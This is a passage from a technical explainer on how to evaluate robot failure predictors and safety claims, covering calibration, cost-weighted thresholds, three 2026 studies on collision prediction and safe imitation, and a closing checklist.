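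If the predictor outputs probabilities, the operators should also check its calibration error. They sort the test cases into bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction $\bar p_b$ in each bin with the share $f_b$ that actually failed:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b - f_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ cases fall in bin $b$. A low value is necessary but not sufficient. If 2% of runs fail, a predictor that outputs 0.02 for every command has a calibration error of zero and can't tell one command from another.

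With calibrated probabilities, operators can calculate the alarm threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If a missed collision is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If the predictor's score is not a calibrated probability, operators have to find the threshold by trying different values on the calibration set.

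The last measurement is the true cost of the command that the planner finally chooses. The operators run that command in fresh rollouts and average the resulting costs. The planner tends to choose commands whose costs the predictor underestimates, and error rates over randomly chosen commands would not reveal this.

### What a higher collision recall costs

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) shows how much the false-positive rate can change the meaning of a result. A simulated wheeled robot crosses a 20 × 20 m area with obstacles. A classifier uses the last second of motion and sensor readings to predict whether a failure will occur in the next five seconds. Straying from the path has a cost of 1, a near miss 5 and a collision 25. All windows from one episode stay on the same side of the data split.

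The first 2,000 episodes contained no collisions, so Ferzana weakened the robot's obstacle avoidance and simulated 600 more, 108 of which ended in a collision. Three versions of logistic regression weighted the training examples differently. The first only balanced the classes, and the second gave each example a weight of $1+2c$, where $c$ is the cost of the failure, so a collision counted 51 times as much as a normal window. The third, adaptive version raised the weight further at high speed, near obstacles and when the sensors were unreliable. Collision recall is the share of pre-collision windows that the classifier flags.

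| Training weights | Collision recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes | 0.850 | 0.235 |
| Fixed cost weights | 0.966 | 0.413 |
| Adaptive cost weights | 0.984 | 0.799 |

The adaptive version reduces missed windows from 15% to 1.6%, but it raises an alarm in four out of five safe windows. An alarm that went off at random four times out of five would have a recall of 0.80. Switching from fixed to adaptive weights catches about 24 more of the 1,341 pre-collision windows but adds nearly 20,000 false alarms, roughly 800 for each extra window caught. Ferzana recommends the fixed weights for most uses.

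To find out whether the adaptive weights improve the predictor or only make it more cautious, Ferzana compared the adaptive and fixed versions at the same false-positive rate of about 0.333, setting the thresholds on separate calibration episodes and testing on the original ones. Recall for near misses was 0.986 with adaptive weights and 0.984 with fixed weights, so nearly all the improvement came from the lower threshold. There is no such comparison for collisions.

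Changing the classifier helped much more. On the original episodes, a boosted-tree model with ordinary balanced weights caught 99.8% of near misses, compared with 85.1% for logistic regression, and had higher precision. Ferzana also reports perfect recall for emergency turns in recordings from a real robot. But those recordings are one continuous run, so windows that share nine of their ten readings could end up on both sides of the split.

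### An accurate predictor and an unsafe policy

A predictor can do well on held-out data and still lead to an unsafe policy. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) trains a network on pairs of short clips to give the safer clip in each pair a higher score. The network takes only the states as input. The method then averages the scores over each whole trajectory, keeps the trajectories with averages above a threshold, and trains a policy to imitate them.

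To choose the threshold, Haroon and Fleming label 200 randomly drawn trajectories as within or over the cost budget. A statistical test starts with the safest-looking 15% of trajectories and admits more as long as the labels support it. The chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the trajectories are unsafe is at most 10%. If even the first selection fails the test, the method issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection. The certificate covers the training data but not the policy, as Haroon and Fleming state clearly.

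The policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, although only four had a certificate. The most striking failure was a swimming robot with a speed limit. The network ordered 99.6% of held-out pairs of clips correctly, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. The pairs were easy to order because they came from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the data. The policy was also trained on the uncertified fallback selection, but only 14.5% of that selection was unsafe, well below the 25% limit. A larger selection based on the same scores gave a policy with a cost of about 15. Haroon and Fleming conclude that the fallback had removed data the policy needed, but costs varied so much between training runs that this explanation is uncertain.

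Networks from different training runs agreed to varying degrees on how to rank individual steps. Among nine tasks examined in detail, agreement was highest for the swimming robot, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and lowest, at 0.79, for a navigation task whose policy stayed within budget. Only one of the nine policies was unsafe, which is too few to measure how agreement relates to safety in general but enough to show that high agreement doesn't prove safety. The five critics in the earlier example similarly agreed on the wrong cost at 1.4 m/s.

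Even when trajectories were labeled using their true costs, a policy that imitated only those within the budget still exceeded it in three of the 15 tasks, including the swimming one. The larger excesses came from imitation errors, which can accumulate over a run.

Haroon and Fleming therefore also tested the finished policies directly, with 2,000 new episodes for each training run. An episode could cost up to 1,000, and they used a bound on the average that allows for this range:

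$$\mathbb{E}[G] \le \bar G + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7B\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Here $V$ is the sample variance, $B$ is the largest possible cost, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. At 90% confidence, the last term alone is 71 for 100 episodes, which makes a budget of 20 impossible to confirm. With 2,000 episodes the term is 3.5, and the bound was within budget for every training run in ten of the 15 tasks. The delivery robot would take 83 hours to complete 2,000 episodes.

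Statistics about the selected data, such as its size and the fraction that was unsafe, each explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost between training runs of the same task, so finding the bad runs required testing the policies.

### A policy's confidence is a poor collision warning

Engineers sometimes treat a policy's own scores as a safety signal, assuming that the policy is less confident in dangerous situations. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested this on six published agents that follow written directions through simulated homes. For each decision, the study recorded whether a collision occurred within the next three actions. It then compared several possible warnings by AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen decision before a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen other decision, so guessing gives 0.5.

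| Warning signal | AUROC on the main benchmark |
|---|---|
| The policy's scores (spread, lead of the top choice, probability of stopping) | 0.301–0.673 |
| Distance to obstacles from depth images | 0.759–0.832 |
| Whether an earlier forward step from the same position was blocked | 0.862–0.981 |

A value of 0.301 is still informative, because reversing the signal gives 0.699. But the direction differed between agents and signals, so the operators would have to calibrate each policy separately. The high values for movement history come from agents that push repeatedly against the same obstacle, so movement history can't be used to predict the first contact. At positions where the agent had not been stuck before, the depth signal still scored 0.714 to 0.851, while the policy's scores ranged from 0.478 to 0.645.

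Pham and colleagues then built a simple guard that uses depth and movement history to block risky forward steps. In the setting where obstacles stop an agent, it removed 62% to 98% of the steps with a collision and raised the success rate of all five agents tested. They haven't tried it on a physical robot.

Success rates alone would not have shown how often agents touched obstacles. In the usual setting, where agents slide along obstacles, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included a contact, and the agent with the highest success rate also had the highest share of such runs. Some navigation software also misses contacts because it counts a collision only when the agent fails to move. An agent that slides along a wall is still moving, so this rule labelled 78% to 88% of the runs with a contact as clean. A predictor trained or tested on such labels could appear accurate while missing most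 contacts.

### A checklist for safety claims

For someone who has to judge a claim that an untried command or a new policy is safe, these checks are a reasonable start:

- Count independent rollouts and the failures among them, and ignore the number of time steps.
- Make sure that no rollout is in both the training and the test data, and look for a test on commands that the training data left out.
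- Find out how the team defined a failure, and whether a supervisor's interventions or the simulator's settings could have hidden some.
- Compare the policy, planner and conditions in the calibration runs with those in the claim.
- Read the false-negative and false-positive rates at the same threshold, and check that the team fixed that threshold before the test.
- Ask for the measured cost of the commands the planner chose, including the worst runs.
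- Identify the assumption that links the logged commands to the untried one, and ask what evidence supports it beyond the log.
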